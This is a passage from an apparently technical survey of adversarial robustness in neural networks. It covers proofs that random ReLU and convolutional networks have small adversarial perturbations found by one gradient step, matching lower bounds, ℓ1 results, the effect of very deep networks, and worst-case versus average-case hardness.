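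Even within these networks, the results cover only the inputs that the solver could handle. For the standard version of CIFAR10 B, the mean overestimate of 1.4% is an average over only the 56.3% of cases that MIPVerify solved. The attacks may be just as accurate on the other 43.7%, or much less so. As the string instance shows, cases that are hard for an exact solver needn't be hard for an attack, but it would be risky to assume that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated.

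Evidence about larger networks can be gathered without exact solvers. If a certified bound and an attack agree within 5% on some image, r0 is known within 5% for that image, whatever the size of the network. The brackets from 2018 were far too wide for this on deep networks. The tools of 2026 are much stronger, but the competition tests them at fixed radii, so it doesn't measure how narrow a bracket they could achieve. Kaulen's classifiers come closest to a test at scale, with about 95% of the runs settled, but he trained those networks to be easy to certify.

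## Networks with random weights

Networks with random weights are the only ones for which mathematicians have worked out the typical size of r0, not just how hard it can be to approximate in the worst case. Training usually starts from random weights, so these results describe untrained networks.

The theorems fix an input x with d coordinates and draw the weights independently, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero. Most cover networks without bias terms, whose output F(x) is as likely to be positive as negative. The quantity r0 is the distance from x to the nearest input where F has the opposite sign. Distances below are in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

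### The typical distance

Without a hidden layer, F(x) = w·x and r0 = |w·x|/‖w‖. For a random direction w, |w·x| is typically about 1/√d of its maximum, ‖w‖·‖x‖, so r0 is typically about ‖x‖/√d. A 28 by 28 pixel image has d = 784, so if we scale it to length 28, r0 is typically about 1, or 3.6% of the image's length.

For networks with hidden layers, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that following the gradient in small steps flips the output's sign within the same distance, up to a logarithmic factor, if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof shows that the gradient can't become small near x, because a random matrix that maps many values to few can still reach every output direction after some of its inputs switch off.

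Later papers relaxed the limits on width and replaced the many small gradient steps with one. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covered networks with one hidden layer wider than the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width.

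Convolutional networks, which are common for images, reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth also have nearby adversarial examples, but the proof gives no way to find them and its bound on the distance isn't optimal. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step finds adversarial examples at a distance of the optimal order. Their theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that it holds for ReLU too.

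In the table, γ is the allowed probability of failure.

| Work | Hidden layers | Width | Change found, as a fraction of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | any fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last | 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 1 | from about d·log² d to exp(d^0.24) | constant × √(log(1/γ)/d) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed number | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | the same, with a constant exponential in depth |
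| Montanari and Wu | 1 or more | no upper limit | s/√d, where s can grow as slowly as we like |
| Daniely and Mehalel | any fixed number, convolutional | must not grow much between layers | constant × 1/√d |

Bubeck and colleagues use random signs for the output weights and draw the other weights from a normal distribution. The overall scale of the weights does not matter for ReLU networks without bias terms, because rescaling a layer by a positive factor only multiplies the output by that factor.

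### Why one gradient step is enough

Take Bubeck and colleagues' network with k hidden units and scale x to length √d:

F(x) = (a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k·max(0, w_k·x))/√k.

Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1, so the sums wᵢ·x are of order 1. Because the signs aᵢ are random, the terms largely cancel, and F(x) has a typical size of about 0.7. The gradient combines aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on, about half of them, and its length is also about 0.7. If the gradient stayed constant, moving x a distance of |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖ in the direction that shrinks |F| fastest would bring the output to zero. That distance is about 1, while x has length √d.

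Without biases, a network of any fixed depth satisfies F(x) = ∇F(x)·x. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient points in a uniformly random direction, because each unit is on or off with equal probability regardless of the earlier layers' outputs. So F(x) is about 1/√d of ‖∇F(x)‖·‖x‖, as it is without a hidden layer.

The step also works only if the gradient stays nearly the same along the way. The gradient changes only when units switch on or off, and a unit can switch only if wᵢ·x is close to zero. Moving a distance of 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x turns the input by about 1/√d radians, which switches a fraction 1/(π√d) of the units. For d = 784, 1.1% of the units switch and the gradient changes by about 15% of its length. Both percentages fall as d grows.

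This calculation assumes a direction chosen without looking at the weights, but the gradient depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues handle this dependence by proving that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction at once. Their proofs check a fine grid of points around x, and their limits on width come from this step. Montanari and Wu prove only that F is nearly linear along the gradient. Which units are on at x depends only on each weight vector's component along x, so their proof can treat the remaining components as freshly drawn.

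An attacker can also succeed without knowing the gradient at x. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network is a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values. The gradient of the linear function points along a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k everywhere. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step in this direction works too, so the same direction works for most inputs. The output changes more slowly in this direction than along the gradient at x, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long.

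### A lower bound that nearly matches

A nearly constant gradient also limits how close an adversarial example can be. Suppose that within distance R of x the gradient never differs from its value at x by more than a fraction ε of its length. The output then changes by at most (1 + ε)·‖∇F(x)‖ per unit of distance, and by at least (1 − ε)·‖∇F(x)‖ along the gradient. Therefore

|F(x)|/((1 + ε)·‖∇F(x)‖) ≤ r0 ≤ |F(x)|/((1 − ε)·‖∇F(x)‖),

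provided that the upper bound is less than R.

Bartlett and colleagues' lemmas establish these conditions, with an ε that goes to zero as the widths grow. So for most random networks of fixed depth within the lemmas' width limits, |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖ approximates r0 in ℓ2 within a factor that tends to 1, although Bartlett and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Computing this ratio takes one evaluation of the network and one of its gradient.

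The proof needs extremely wide networks to approach this limit. The narrowest layer must be wider than C(log w)²⁴⁰ˡ, where C is a constant, w is the width of the widest layer and l is the number of hidden layers. Even if C were 1, a network with one hidden layer as wide as its input would need more than 10⁷⁸⁰ hidden units. Bartlett and colleagues didn't try to optimise these numbers, and the 15% figure above suggests that networks become nearly linear at much smaller widths.

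The estimate also isn't a certified bound, because it is wrong on some rare networks and we can't tell from the calculation which ones. A verifier can get a valid bound by finding the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplying these factors together, which gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If all layers are as wide as the input and each weight has variance 1/d, each hidden layer's matrix stretches some vectors by a factor of about 2, while the actual gradient shrinks by a factor of about √2 per hidden layer. The certified radius is then too low by a factor of about 2.8 for one hidden layer, 8 for two and 23 for three. So for any fixed depth, this factor is bounded on typical networks of this shape.

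The true Lipschitz constant grows much more slowly with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, scale the weights so that each layer preserves the length of its input on average, which makes F(x) about as large as ‖x‖. For wide networks with h hidden layers and no added constants, they prove that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is √(d·ln(e·h)), up to constant factors. The square root of ln(e·h) is 1 for one hidden layer and 1.8 for ten. For any fixed depth, dividing |F(x)| by this constant gives a lower bound on r0 of order ‖x‖/√d on most networks. This bound matches the distance one gradient step achieves, up to a constant factor that depends on the depth and the allowed probability of failure.

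### What is known in ℓ1

Weng and colleagues' theorem is about ℓ1, where the results for random networks are weaker. Without a hidden layer, the smallest adversarial change in ℓ1 is to a single coordinate. For the image of length 28, that coordinate typically has to change by about 8, nearly a third of the image's length. The near-linearity theorems cover only much smaller ℓ2 distances, so they don't show how a network with hidden layers behaves under a change this large.

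There are still bounds on both sides. For an input of length √d, an ℓ2 change of size about 1 has an ℓ1 size of at most about √d. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove that r0 in ℓ1 is at least of order √d/(ln d)^(3/2) for most random networks, which can have added constants, in the limit of infinite width. Montanari and Wu's upper bound has no width limit, so where both results apply, the upper and lower bounds on r0 differ by a factor of about (ln d)^(3/2). That gap is narrow for large d, but too wide to show that a factor of ln d is achievable on typical networks.

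The constants in the lower bound are also poor, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For a fully connected network and an input of length 28 with 784 coordinates, the bound guarantees only that r0, measured in ℓ1, is at least about 0.014 with 95% probability.

A global Lipschitz constant does even worse. Dirksen and colleagues find that it has the same order in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, which gives a lower bound of about 1 for an input of length √d. That bound is too low by nearly a factor of √d, because the constant reflects the steepest single coordinate anywhere in the input space, but every coordinate is much less steep near a typical x.

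De Palma and colleagues also show how unusual adversarial directions are. If we pick a direction without looking at the weights, most networks keep the same decision until the ℓ2 norm of the change reaches a constant fraction of ‖x‖. Along the gradient, a change of only about ‖x‖/√d is enough to alter the decision.

### Very deep networks

All the upper bounds above assume a fixed number of layers, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that some limit on depth is necessary. They consider networks with at least d³ hidden layers of equal width, where the width is at least a large power of the depth. With probability at least 0.9, the output varies by a small fraction over all inputs of length 1, so it has the same sign for every nonzero input and r0 is infinite.

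This happens because each random ReLU layer brings the directions of its inputs closer together. The angle between two opposite inputs is 180° before the first layer, and about 90°, 71° and 60° after the first, second and third layers. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction, so the output is almost the same for all of them. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how r0 changes between these two extremes of depth.

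### Worst-case and average-case hardness

The set cover network lacks the property that makes random networks easy, because its gradient vanishes long before the boundary. The hardness result is still consistent with the results for random networks. Weng and colleagues' theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails to achieve the required approximation factor on some networks, but it doesn't establish how many. The reduction produces networks whose weights follow an exact pattern, mostly zeros and ones, and a network with independent normal weights has probability zero of matching such a pattern. An algorithm could therefore fail on every network the reduction produces and still succeed on almost all random ones.

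Set cover itself shows the same difference. Suppose there are n elements and n sets, and a coin flip decides whether each set contains each element. Every element then lies in about half of the sets, so at each step some set covers about half of the remaining elements, and the greedy algorithm needs about log₂ n sets. Counting the possible covers shows that the ratio of this number to the size of the smallest cover tends to 1 as n grows. The greedy algorithm is therefore nearly optimal on these instances, although its worst-case guarantee is much weaker.

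Proving hardness for typical networks would require a reduction that produces networks resembling random draws from the distribution being studied. None of the reductions from set cover, cuts or logical formulas does this. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their own reductions do not account for how likely the resulting networks are to arise in practice.

### Random weights and trained weights

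Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so none of these proofs applies to a trained network. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

Some experiments suggest that training does not greatly change the typical adversarial distance. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 units per hidden layer to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√d is 1. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few times that distance. De Palma and colleagues report that training on MNIST hardly changed the adversarial distance, while training on CIFAR10 reduced it by a factor of about 3.

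De Palma and colleagues also describe one kind of training to which their lower bound does apply. A random network labels the training inputs, and the learner then draws a second network at random from those that fit the labels, weighted by their original probabilities. Averaged over all possible labellings, the second network has the same distribution as an untrained one, so the same bound holds. This argument assumes that the labels come from a random network, which isn't true of real photographs.

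Adversarial training can remove the near-linearity. Bubeck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained against one-step attacks resisted them fairly well but failed against multi-step attacks. If the gradient had stayed nearly constant up to the boundary, one step would have been enough to cross it.

A network that looks normally trained is not guaranteed to be robust either. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, and then change its decisions with tiny, secretly chosen perturbations.
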